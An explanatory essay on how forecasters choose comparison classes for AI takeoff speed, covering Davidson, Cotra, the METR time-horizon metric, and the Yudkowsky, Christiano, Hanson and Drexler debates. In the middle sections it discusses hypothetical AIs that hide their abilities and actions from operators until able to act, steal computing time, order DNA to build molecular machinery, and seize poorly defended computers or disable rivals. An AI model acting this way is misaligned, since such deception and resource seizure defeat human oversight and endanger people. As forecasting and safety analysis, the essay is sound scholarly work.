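# Choosing a comparison class for AI takeoff forecasts: superintelligence in a human world, or slightly better AI in a world already changed by AI

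## What a takeoff forecast compares AI with

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from having a limited effect on the world to vastly exceeding human ability. Most forecasts of it end at or near superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Estimates of its length range from weeks to decades, partly because forecasters disagree about the evidence and partly because they compare AI with different things. A forecaster who pictures superintelligence arriving in a world where only people have written software and searched for drugs will expect enormous effects. Another may agree on every fact about the technology but expect modest effects, because they picture a system somewhat better than last year's arriving in a world where last year's is already at work.

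### Takeoff in capabilities and takeoff in effects

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic definition of takeoff speed as the time between the first roughly human-level system and one far beyond the combined intellect of humanity. Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), which catalogues rival usages, lists Bostrom's bands as minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one. Other writers in the catalogue use the term differently. The economist Robin Hanson is known as a "slow takeoff" thinker because he doubted that a single project would outpace the rest of the world, yet he argued that AI could double the whole economy in months.

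Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, makes a more useful distinction between capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff. Capabilities takeoff is the speed at which AI systems collectively approach and pass human intelligence. Davidson mainly measures it as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Impact takeoff is how long AI takes to go from having a significant effect on the world to having a transformative one, comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

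AI's impact can grow more slowly or more quickly than its capabilities. Capabilities might advance rapidly while regulation and safety concerns hold back adoption for decades. Or the delay before adoption might shrink as systems improve, so that impact grows faster than capabilities. Impact is often measured by economic output. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, for instance, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. But output can lag far behind capability. In Davidson's growth model, if physical capital and technology stay fixed, even unlimited cognitive labour raises GDP only about fourfold, because cognitive labour alone can't do physical work such as pouring concrete.

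*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), divides the sequence into finer stages. A capability first exists, probably only inside the company that built it. Then people build it into widely used products, and later it affects productivity, labour markets or national security. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

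Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk at Planned Obsolescence, thinks that much of the remaining disagreement about that risk is over the time between human-level AI and a transformed world. She suspects that many people who are not especially worried expect human-level AI soon and a transformed world much later. She measures takeoff by how fast physical technology would advance once AI had automated all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries and robotics. The measure is the number of years of progress, at the old human pace, that those fields would make in each calendar year. On the fast view she describes, AI would produce in weeks or months technology that would have taken humans centuries. Skeptics expect research to go modestly faster, or merely to avoid slowing down.

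### Reference classes

The baseline in Cotra's yardstick is what human scientists achieved over the last twenty years or so. Every takeoff forecast needs a baseline, and choosing one means choosing a reference class, the set of cases the forecaster treats as similar to the one at hand.

The term "outside view" comes from the study of planning. Someone estimating the length of a kitchen renovation takes the inside view by adding up the days for plumbing, wiring and tiling, and the outside view by finding out how long the neighbours' kitchens took. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) traced over-optimistic forecasts to the inside view, because people who treat a problem as unique neglect the statistics of the past. PMI's *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes the remedy as collecting a sample of similar projects and seeing how long they took.

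Kahneman saw the difference himself on a team writing a school curriculum. The members' own estimates were far off, but a comparison with other teams was strikingly accurate. In McKinsey Quarterly, he called that accuracy a fluke and based his case for the outside view on a more general argument, that it shows roughly where the answer lies "if the reference class is properly chosen".

That condition is hard to meet. The kitchen belongs to the class of kitchens in old houses, the class of jobs by this builder and the class of renovations begun in December, and each class has its own average. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek writes in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the probability of an event can change with how one classifies it. He argues that all the main interpretations of probability face versions of the problem, though people usually associate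 it with the one that equates probability with frequency.

Forecasts for AI depend heavily on the comparison class. A forecaster who compares AI with electricity would expect slow gains, because electrifying American factories raised productivity only two to four decades after the first adoption, according to research that Sarma and colleagues cite. One who compares it with online software would expect much faster adoption, since ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Cotra describes a similar split between people who see human-level AI as the next innovation that keeps economic growth at 2% a little longer and people who see it as something like first contact with an advanced alien species. Extrapolating a trend also requires choosing a comparison class, since a trend is itself a class of cases. Barnett points out that someone who extended the progress of the eighteenth century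 into the nineteenth would have missed the industrial revolution.

An appeal to "the outside view" cannot settle the matter either. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo complained that people were using the phrase for many different methods, only one of which was counting similar past cases, and recommended that they name the method they meant.

### Two comparisons and four situations

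Two baselines matter most in takeoff forecasts. In the unprepared-world comparison, the forecaster imagines a very capable AI acting in a world that only humans have optimised. In the predecessor comparison, the forecaster estimates what a modestly better AI adds to a world that slightly weaker systems have already changed. Neither comparison is more of an outside view than the other. For example, a forecaster could estimate the effect of a modest improvement from past model releases, which would be an outside view, or by working through what a particular model would do in a particular laboratory, which would be an inside view.

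The two comparisons differ in two ways, which can vary independently. The first is the capability gap between the new system and the best one people could use before it. The second is the state of the world, meaning how far people have put earlier AI to use, made the improvements it could find and adapted to its presence.

| State of the world | Small capability gap | Large capability gap |
|---|---|---|
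| Weaker AI has already changed it | Predecessor comparison: a slightly better model replaces one that firms were using heavily | A sudden advance reaches firms that have already taken the gains within reach of weaker AI |
| Only humans have optimised it | A slightly better model arrives where hardly anyone used the previous one | Unprepared-world comparison: a very capable model arrives where hardly anyone has used AI |

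Two mixed cases are easy to overlook. In the first, a slightly better model enters a field that has ignored AI. Its effect may be large because the field still has easy gains, meaning improvements within reach of a given AI system that nobody has yet made. Most of that effect is due to the field's neglect of the earlier model, which could have made many of the same improvements. In the second, a much stronger system enters a world that has already made full use of weaker AI. The easy gains are gone, so the effect depends on how much the new system can improve that the weaker ones could not.

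A large gap can arise even when the technology improves gradually. Suppose a laboratory trains ten models over two years, each a little better than the last, and uses them all in its own research but releases only the tenth. Inside the laboratory, the predecessor comparison is the right one at each step. Outside, firms that have barely adopted AI meet a system ten steps ahead of anything they could have used, so for them the unprepared-world comparison is close to the truth. Sarma and colleagues note that legal, regulatory or strategic constraints could keep a system inside its developer in this way. Davidson describes an extreme case in which regulation keeps AI's economic effect close to zero until a misaligned system suddenly and forcibly disempowers humanity.

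A forecaster may therefore need both comparisons for the same model on the same day, comparing it with its predecessor to forecast the pace of AI research and with an unprepared world to forecast the economy.

### The research multiplier

The usual measure of AI's contribution to AI research is a research multiplier, which is how many times faster the research runs with AI help than it would with humans alone. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of the AI 2027 scenario, defines its multiplier as the number of weeks a company would need without AI help to make the algorithmic progress it makes in one week with help.

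The multiplier describes the whole research process, which can speed up much less than a single task within it. The forecast assumes that an AI better than the best human programmers would make coding about 100 times faster, but it puts the multiplier at only 5, because researchers would still have to decide what to try next and wait for experiments to run.

The world without AI help is hypothetical, so Kokotajlo and Lifland have to specify it. In their version, the company's human staff grows at its historical rate, and AI may be the subject of an experiment or a source of training data but may not write code or propose ideas. METR (2025), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, also used a human baseline but took it from the historical record. It considered a threefold acceleration, in which a year's worth of progress at the 2018–2024 pace happens every four months. It measured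 progress in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The increase from an older model to a newer one is the factor by which a developer would have had to scale up the older model's computing power to match the newer model using the older algorithms.

A human baseline leaves out the speedup that earlier AI systems already provide. Suppose one system makes research 8 times as fast as unaided humans could do it, and its successor makes it 10 times as fast. A research programme that would take humans 40 months takes 5 months with the first system and 4 months with the second. The second system saves 36 months compared with unaided humans, but compared with the first system it increases research speed by 25% and saves one month.

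Both figures are correct. The tenfold figure compares the current pace of research with what humans could do alone, while the 25% figure compares it with the pace just before the new system arrived. A forecaster who confuses the two can count the first system's help twice. If they take a trend that already includes that help and multiply it by ten, they will predict research at 80 times the human pace when the true figure is 10.

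The 25% figure holds only if the laboratory was getting the full benefit of the first system. If its researchers had used that system so little that their work ran only twice as fast, and then adopted the second one fully, their pace would rise fivefold. Each system is equally capable in both cases, so the difference comes only from how much the laboratory was already using the first one.

The human baseline stops working at the top of the scale. Kokotajlo and Lifland observe that AI might eventually make discoveries that human civilisation would never have made, which implies an infinite multiplier, and they say they are not sure how to handle this. A comparison with the previous AI system still gives a finite number, as long as that system would eventually have made the same discoveries.

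Comparing each AI system with its predecessor doesn't imply a slow takeoff, because the size of each step doesn't determine how often steps come. Eleven successive steps of 25% multiply the pace of research by more than eleven. They take eleven years if a new system comes every year, but less than one if a new system comes every month. The LessWrong post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* goes further and tentatively suggests that smooth takeoffs will tend to be quicker in calendar time, because AI contributes to AI development throughout, whereas in an abrupt takeoff nobody applies it seriously to that work until near the end. Davidson similarly notes that, for a given difficulty of building human-level AI, a faster takeoff means a longer wait before it, because earlier systems did less to speed up progress.

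### Time horizon

Comparing one system with the next also requires a measure of how far apart they are. Much of the recent debate uses the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They assembled 170 tasks, timed the people who completed them, and recorded how often each AI agent succeeded. For each agent, they fitted a logistic curve relating its chance of success to the time humans needed, and found the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The horizon does not measure how long the agent itself runs.

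An agent's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen, as Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, stresses in its account of the method. An agent that succeeds at hour-long tasks half the time will succeed four times in five only on shorter tasks. The later version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, reports that horizons can also differ by a large factor between task domains and between the groups of people who supply the timings.

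Cunningham and Shetty (2026) argue in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* that an agent's horizon on an optimisation problem also depends on who has already worked on it. An agent can improve an algorithm a great deal if only humans have tuned it, but its horizon is much shorter if other agents have already worked on it. This affects the choice of comparison, because a horizon measured in the first case will overstate what the agent can add in the second.

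## The case for comparing superintelligence with an unprepared human world

Forecasters who picture superintelligence in an unprepared world accept that weaker AI will come first, but they expect it to leave most of the world as humans made it, either because it falls just short of being useful or because people are slow to adopt it. The first system to get past both obstacles would then find improvements nobody had made and computers nobody had secured against it.

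### Good's argument

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. He reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

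In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes Good's argument but treats its conclusion as an open question. A machine might design a slightly better successor, which would then make a smaller improvement, and so on until progress stopped. The outcome depends on what he calls the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much intelligence a system gains by using its existing intelligence to improve itself.

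He illustrates the possibilities with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Its behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced by splitting uranium atoms. While *k* was below 1, each chain of reactions died out. When Fermi raised it to 1.0006, the neutron level began to double every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If *k* had reached 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

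In 2013 Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy with uranium. He relied on the comparison more heavily in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript in which he comments on Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds* and then debates him. Christiano had written that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that a reactor behaves very differently at 0.999 than at 1.001, and that the mediocre stage might come only a month or an hour before the great one.

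Fermi's team did have warning, however. With a steady source of neutrons, the neutron level settles at 1/(1 − *k*) times what the source supplies in each generation, which is 10 times at a *k* of 0.9, 100 times at 0.99 and 1,000 times at 0.999. Fermi's instruments showed the level rising and settling each time his team pulled the control rod out a little further. He could interpret those readings because he understood uranium. Yudkowsky argues that nobody understands AI nearly as well, so a forecaster who simply extended the graph could be surprised.

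### Thresholds for useful work

Yudkowsky thinks many practical achievements have their own thresholds. Christiano argues for gradual change from the premise that a slightly worse AI will precede any incredibly intelligent one. Yudkowsky accepts the premise but denies that the slightly worse AI must have nearly as much effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but none of them flew at a somewhat lower speed. DeepMind's AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, came before AlphaFold 2, but only the second was good enough to start replacing other methods. He adds that no one launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and carried 10% of its transactions.

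In these examples, technology produces ability and ability produces effects, and either step can be abrupt. Yudkowsky thinks AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, added little to existing techniques, yet it broke the trend in playing strength. His example of an abrupt effect is an AI that wants to act against its operators. If it can hide 95% of what it does, it will still get caught, so it has reason to do nothing. Once it can hide everything, it can act, so its behaviour changes abruptly even if its skill at concealment improved smoothly.

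An AI that hid its abilities would also keep the world unprepared. Scott Alexander gives an example in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, published on Astral Codex Ten. An AI has an IQ of 200, which doubles every six months, and it believes it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. Its best strategy is to spend a year pretending to be less able than it is. During that year the economy would gain less from AI than the technology allowed, and people would have little reason to strengthen their defences.

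An obvious objection is that different tasks can have different thresholds. Suppose AI could eventually take over 100 kinds of work, and does each one badly until it reaches some threshold of ability and well after that. If the thresholds are spread evenly, each improvement in AI adds a few more kinds of work, and the total effect grows smoothly even though each kind of work changes abruptly. If 80 kinds of work need the same missing ability, their thresholds coincide and the total effect jumps. The Wright Flyer and AlphaFold 2 show that single tasks can have sharp thresholds, but not that the thresholds of different tasks coincide.

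Yudkowsky replies that many of them do. He expects the decisive system to be the first to acquire what he calls the core of generality, an ability that carries over to a very wide range of problems at once. He thought the systems of 2021 had learned many shallow patterns without acquiring this ability.

Alexander isn't persuaded that AI research, the work that matters most for self-improvement, has a threshold of this kind. In some laboratories, interns do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for the hardest problems, which suggests that some levels of intelligence are enough for two-thirds of the research but not all of it. Alexander argues that Christiano can assume a gradual climb from early coding assistants to superintelligence, while Yudkowsky has to assume terrain "full of gaps", where AI first helps a little, then improves for a long time without becoming more helpful,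 and then becomes superintelligent. Alexander thinks this more specific prediction needs its own evidence.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's main evidence for a core of generality is the human brain. It is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and he attributes most of the remaining difference to better cognitive algorithms. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "technology", but they have far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the planet. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who were good at chipping handaxes and outwitting one another. The same abilities were later enough for chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics, so one fairly small biological change opened up many fields together.

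*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* also draws on the pace of human evolution. If each gain in intelligence had been much harder than the last, the later stages should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. Yudkowsky sees no sign of this in the fossil record, though he admits that the evidence is hard to quantify. He adds that when an organ becomes more efficient, natural selection can either shrink it to save energy or enlarge it to get more out of it. Human ancestors' brains grew, which suggests that extra thinking continued to be useful. He concludes that AI can become much more intelligent without exponentially more hardware.

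Christiano answered that natural selection was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at both could go unused for a long time. But AI companies are trying to build useful systems and will make any simple change that helps. Alexander compares the chimpanzee to a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten for years to set up a sales department. Its sales would leap once it hired salespeople, but only because it had neglected something so obvious.

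In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky concedes that progress should look at least somewhat different when people are deliberately aiming for generality. He maintains that the human case still proves that a modest addition to a chimpanzee-like design can produce an ability that extends far more widely. Engineers might find such an addition before their narrower systems had spread through the economy. This is a fair reply to the claim that a jump cannot happen, but it leaves open how likely one is when thousands of engineers are looking for every improvement along the way.

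Another objection is that much of humanity's advantage comes from language and large populations rather than from individual brains. A person alone could not have built a nuclear reactor. People pass on what they learn, so knowledge accumulates, and a species can start accumulating knowledge only once. If that change accounts for most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees, an AI with a better brain than ours need not open up a similar gap. Yudkowsky, who discussed this objection at length in 2013, answers that humans may have only just become able to accumulate knowledge, since we share ideas through slow speech and years of schooling, whereas AIs might copy skills directly. He also thinks it unlikely that so young a species has already passed every important threshold.

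Human history partly supports this objection. Yudkowsky himself says that the eleventh and twenty-first centuries differ mainly because people had time to build one discovery on another. Modern humans also had precursors. Alexander points out that *Homo erectus* probably had language and spread across most of the Old World, though it was less dominant than modern humans. The comparison with chimpanzees is therefore better evidence for a large eventual difference in power than for a sudden one.

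### Why the world might stay unprepared

An AI that can do useful work will change little if people can't or won't use it. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky says that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and that most of the remaining time is spent on bureaucracy, so an AI that cut the design time to an hour would save almost no time overall. Flawless machine translation would not remove barriers to trade and migration, because most of them have little to do with language. An AI that could build houses would face the same rules that stop people from building them.

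Yudkowsky generalises from such cases to the modern economy, where he thinks small improvements fail and only those large enough to get around its institutions succeed. A slightly better version of e-gold, an early digital currency, would have been illegal, but Bitcoin stayed out of regulators' reach long enough to become worth a trillion dollars. He therefore expects most of the economy to look much the same until an AI can bypass bureaucracy altogether. He also expects research prototypes to be far ahead of anything on sale.

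The argument is much weaker for industries with fewer rules. Christiano named factories, solar panels, robots and semiconductors, and doubted that every country would refuse to use AI in them. Yudkowsky himself said that if he had to bet on a sudden jump in income, he would choose a relatively unregulated product such as Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. AI research consists largely of writing software and running experiments on computers, and a laboratory can generally use its own model for that work without waiting for regulatory approval.

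Christiano accepted that slow enough adoption of AI would produce the outcome Yudkowsky expects. He thought a hard (very fast) takeoff was very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day became willing. They disagreed about whether that would happen.

### What a system past the threshold would find

In the typical scenario of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, an AI starts a series of self-improvements that doesn't level off. It begins by rewriting its own code and by buying or stealing time on computers that already exist, because quick returns compound. An investment that gains 0.1% an hour, with the gains reinvested every hour, grows more than 6,000-fold in a year, so it beats a project that returns 100-fold over the whole year. The AI would leave slow investments such as chip factories until it had used up the fast ones.

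In one scenario, an AI learns to predict the structures of proteins. It then emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular machinery. The scenario relies on services that people set up with only human customers in mind. In a 2008 blog debate with Hanson, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Yudkowsky also suggested that one AI might take over all the poorly defended computing power on the internet and then defend it against other AIs.

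The scenario also assumes that humanity has left a great deal undone. Yudkowsky suspects that the computing power humanity effectively applies to a problem such as designing better AI may be no more than a moderately well-funded project could buy. He starts with a crude estimate of humanity's total brainpower. Seven billion people, each with 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and 100 signals a second, make up roughly 10²⁶ operations a second. That total sounds impossible for a single AI project to match, but he reduces it because most people are not scientists, and scientists sleep, attend meetings, spend years learning what others already know and can't copy an expert's skill from one brain to another.

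Yudkowsky doesn't estimate the size of most of the deductions, so his conclusion is a guess. One of his illustrations is a chess match that Garry Kasparov won against a team of thousands, which seemed to show how poorly people combine their thinking. Yudkowsky later added a note that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which weakens the evidence substantially. A weaker AI could also remove some of these inefficiencies before a superintelligence arrived, since it too could work all night and run in many copies.

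Protein structure prediction is an example of a weaker AI making an advance that was expected from a stronger one. In 2013 Yudkowsky treated it as a problem that an AI would solve late in a run of self-improvement, with molecular nanotechnology likely to follow very soon. AlphaFold 2, a specialised program that does not improve itself, then made great progress on the problem, and he said in 2021 that it had not much affected the real world. Predicting a protein's shape is a long way from designing a molecular factory, so this doesn't refute his scenario. But it does show that weaker AI will already have made some of the gains he expected from a self-improving AI.

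A superintelligence may also face other advanced AIs. Yudkowsky contrasts a local takeoff, in which one project pulls far ahead, with a global one, in which many AIs trade improvements and advance together. China could grow faster than Australia by importing knowledge from other countries, but chimpanzees could not import human genes, so they fell further behind. Yudkowsky leans towards a local takeoff because he expects such large returns on self-improvement that a seven-day lead could become impossible to close. The leader could then shut down its rivals, leaving what Bostrom calls a singleton. But Hanson argued that successful AI techniques would converge, which would make improvements easier to share. Yudkowsky said that this argument and the faster progress brought by open-source chess programs had moved him significantly towards taking a global takeoff seriously. In a global takeoff,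 the most advanced AI would have to compete with others nearly as good.

### A sudden end without a boom

Christiano's essay describes fast takeoff as a leap in economic growth from 3% a year to 3,000%, without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky objects that this is not his view. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he says he mainly expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds", so economic statistics would never show growth of 3,000%.

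Yudkowsky's forecast follows from the earlier steps. If weaker systems either fall short of the important thresholds or are limited by regulation, AI will add little to world output. The system that crosses the thresholds won't need to sell anything, so its arrival won't appear as a boom either. He thinks world output is unusually stable and tends to return to its trend after a disturbance. He grants that an AI consuming the solar system would technically double output within a year, but sees no reason to expect a four-year doubling first.

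This makes the view hard to test. Christiano complained that it predicts extraordinary events at the end but nothing unusual beforehand, so Yudkowsky could not claim credit for years in which AI improved steadily. Alexander says more bluntly that the two men's worlds look identical until everyone is dead. An economy that AI has not yet transformed is consistent with Yudkowsky's forecast, but also with AI never having much effect.

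Some evidence could still count against Yudkowsky's view. He said that if world output grew by 10% in a year, clearly because AI had spread everywhere, he would feel relatively comfortable agreeing that Christiano's forecast had begun to come true. He also allowed for large AI businesses before the end, including much better coding assistants and a hundred-billion-dollar industry in romantic chatbots, so AI revenue alone can't show which forecast is right. A better test is whether weaker systems are already doing, at a lower level, what he expects only the decisive system to do.

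### Hanson's objection

Hanson objected to the method in the 2008 debate, arguing that it is far too easy to invent new concepts and mechanisms. He thought people should show that a concept is useful in familiar cases before they apply it to the distant future. "Cognitive reinvestment" and the "core of generality" have not passed that test. Hanson preferred to reason from the few earlier occasions when economic growth sped up.

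In Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson draws a comparison with an imaginary company called UberTool, which develops tools for making better tools, keeps the improvements to itself and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He says the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart came closest to trying this. Engelbart proposed in 1962 to use computers to build rapidly improving tools, and by 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concludes that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asks why a small team of AIs should do any better than Engelbart's.

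Yudkowsky attributed the difference largely to how quickly a project's output becomes an input to further improvement. Engelbart's tools helped his researchers but could not redesign their brains, whereas an AI could rewrite the system that does its thinking. The distinction is real, but it also means that Engelbart's project cannot confirm the theory, because self-improvement failed there under weak feedback and there was no comparable project with strong feedback.

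His broader reply, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, borrows from the economist Robert Lucas. In the 1970s, governments learned that an observed trade-off between inflation and unemployment shifted once they tried to exploit it, because people changed their expectations. Lucas concluded that forecasters need to model the causes of a pattern when those causes are about to change. Yudkowsky applies this to Moore's law, under which human engineers doubled computing power about every 18 months. If the engineers were themselves programs running on the computers they designed, the next doublings would take 18 months, then 9, then 4.5, and the infinite series would add up to 36 months.

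He doesn't believe that figure, because physical limits would intervene and faster thinkers would still have to wait for experiments. He claims only that progress would run well ahead of the old trend, and that anyone who expects it to stay on schedule must explain why chips would become harder to design just as the designers speed up. He also thinks past cases are a poor guide when people can't agree which ones are relevant. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose the farming and industrial revolutions, and an online commenter chose past beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true.

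This is a good argument against extending a human trend unchanged into a period when humans no longer do the work, but it doesn't show how quickly the change would come. Yudkowsky conceded that his model made only vague qualitative predictions, and he wrote in 2013 that the interval between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence might be years, months, days or seconds. The choice of comparison depends on that interval. The superintelligence will meet the world as humans left it if the interval lasts seconds, but over years a succession of weaker systems will have had time to work on that world first.

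## The case for comparing each system with its predecessors

Robin Hanson, Paul Christiano and K. Eric Drexler all expect weaker AI to change the world before superintelligence arrives. Hanson argues from economic history, Christiano from the way people usually develop technology, and Drexler from the way companies build and sell AI.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson treats advanced AI as a possible cause of the next great acceleration in economic growth, so his reference class is the earlier accelerations. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 2000) fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. Three modes of exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry, described the data well. In each mode, output grew by a factor of a few hundred, and it grew about a hundred times faster than in the mode before. The change from farming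 to industry was smoother than the change from hunting to farming because industry complemented farming, whereas farming replaced hunting.

In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson estimated that world output was doubling about every 15 years and that the doubling time was slowly approaching six years, which would be 150 times as fast as growth under farming. If a fourth mode brought another speedup of that size, the doubling time would fall from six years to about two weeks. Hanson thought such a change might come within a century, though he said the data suggested this only weakly.

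Hanson and Yudkowsky both think growth could become explosive, but they disagree about who would benefit. In his 2013 blog post *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson compared the arrival of humans, the start of farming and the start of industry. He concluded that each had spread its gains more equally than the last, and that all three came mainly from better ways of sharing innovations. If AI followed that pattern, many firms and countries would trade improvements, and no single project would get far ahead of its customers and competitors.

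A trend based on three cases is weak evidence. One of the three, the arrival of humans, is also one of Yudkowsky's main examples. Its gains were the least equally shared, since chimpanzees got nothing from human inventions. Farming and industry spread because people could copy their neighbours' crops and machines, and Hanson's forecast depends on AI developers being able to copy one another in the same way.

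### "Reference class tennis"

In 2012 Yudkowsky complained that arguments about AI often turn into "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps returning to its favourite comparison. The possible analogies are unlimited, and he thought Hanson had settled on farming and industry as the one true analogy and could not be talked out of it. He preferred his conversations with Bostrom, in which they imagined building a particular AI and tried to work out what it would do.

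Hanson replied that he had never claimed there was one true analogy and that he used the earlier accelerations only as a weak starting estimate. He accepted that an AI's ability to redesign its own mind would be new. But he argued that dozens of factors affecting growth had come and gone over a few million years, and the growth rate had risen suddenly and lastingly only three times. One more factor would probably not cause another such rise unless there was reason to think it unusually powerful. He thought people should look for that reason in the economics of growth, where a large community of researchers had already tested its concepts on real problems.

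Hanson's rule gives forecasters a way to choose between comparisons, which partly answers the charge. Its weakness is that economists developed those concepts for economies in which humans do the research, and Yudkowsky doubts they will still apply once AI does it. But Yudkowsky's own method also requires choosing a comparison, because anyone who imagines switching on a particular AI has to say what other AI exists at the time.

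### Christiano's slightly worse AI

According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano took over the gradualist side of the debate from Hanson with his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which revived some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones. Christiano's basic argument is that a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes before the best version because it is easier to build, and that a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would have almost as large an effect. He thinks this reasoning has an excellent historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

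Christiano used the same reasoning against several arguments for a sudden jump. If a powerful AI can improve itself, a slightly worse one can too, only more slowly. If a powerful AI can be put to use much faster than today's systems, the time needed for a slightly worse one will fall somewhere in between. If scaling up a trained model produces a leap in ability, someone will already have scaled up a worse model and got a smaller leap. Yudkowsky's argument about thresholds challenges the second premise. Christiano's argument also assumes enough time between systems, since an AI that exists for only a month before its successor can't transform an economy, however capable it is. Christiano guessed that very powerful AI would arrive years before incredibly powerful AI.

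In a passage he later debated with Yudkowsky, Christiano wrote that the main disagreement is about what happens before superintelligent AI exists. Elsewhere he imagined an AI that is to human-level AI what a chimpanzee is to a human. Because its developers would have designed it to be useful, he thought it would almost certainly have been enough to give its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else in 2018. But he expected that by the time anyone could build it, other people would have systems nearly as good. Two forecasters could agree about what this AI can do and still disagree about its effect, because they picture it arriving in different worlds.

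Christiano also wrote that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger effect sooner. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky called this misleading, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence to arrive later. Christiano's claim is true if the date of superintelligence is fixed. If two forecasters both expect it in 2040, the one who expects a slow takeoff will predict enormous changes during the 2030s, while the other may predict few before 2040. But if the first forecaster expects superintelligence in 2060, those changes may not begin until the 2050s.

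### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

Christiano made the disagreement measurable by predicting that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with the 3% he takes as normal. The four-year period must end before the one-year period begins. Otherwise the prediction could hardly fail, because output will normally double over any four years that include a one-year doubling. He also predicted an eight-year doubling, at about 9% a year, before the first two-year doubling, at about 41%.

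Christiano's test comes from his interest in past doubling times. His post *Hyperbolic growth* lists them from the year 0. The first doubling took 1,000 years, and the next four took 600, 200, 100 and 40. The shortest took 15 years and ended in 1975, after which doublings slowed to 20 years or more. No doubling on the list took less than a third as long as the one before it. Going straight from doublings of more than four years to a doubling in one year would be a sharper change than any of these, and he has said he set the threshold roughly so that a fast takeoff would break every plausible precedent. But the list begins long after people took up farming, so it leaves out the sharper of Hanson's two transitions.

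Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is demanding. Suppose growth is 3%, 5%, 10% and 30% in four successive years and then reaches 100%. Output rises by only about 55% over the first four years, so this counts as a fast takeoff under his definition, even though growth had reached 30% the year before. Astral Codex Ten reports that Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

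### Drexler's AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned the idea that superintelligence would be a single agent with goals of its own. He pictured a growing range of AI services, each performing a kind of task, such as translating text or designing a product. Developing new AI also consists of tasks, so companies can automate it piece by piece. As they do, AI research speeds up and produces better tools for further research. This is recursive self-improvement across an industry of tools and developers, and it doesn't require any system to rewrite itself.

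Drexler therefore concluded that any technique that would let an agent improve itself would also help developers improve their products, and that they would use it for that first. By the time someone built a superintelligent agent that could modify itself, the world would probably already have superintelligent services for a very wide range of tasks. Such an agent would be easier to build by then, but there would be less reason to build it, and other AI systems could compete with it and check its work. Drexler did not think this made AI safe, since the same services could help people build dangerous agents or carry out attacks. He also didn't expect slow progress, arguing that human oversight need not hold back fast, recursive improvement in the basic technology.

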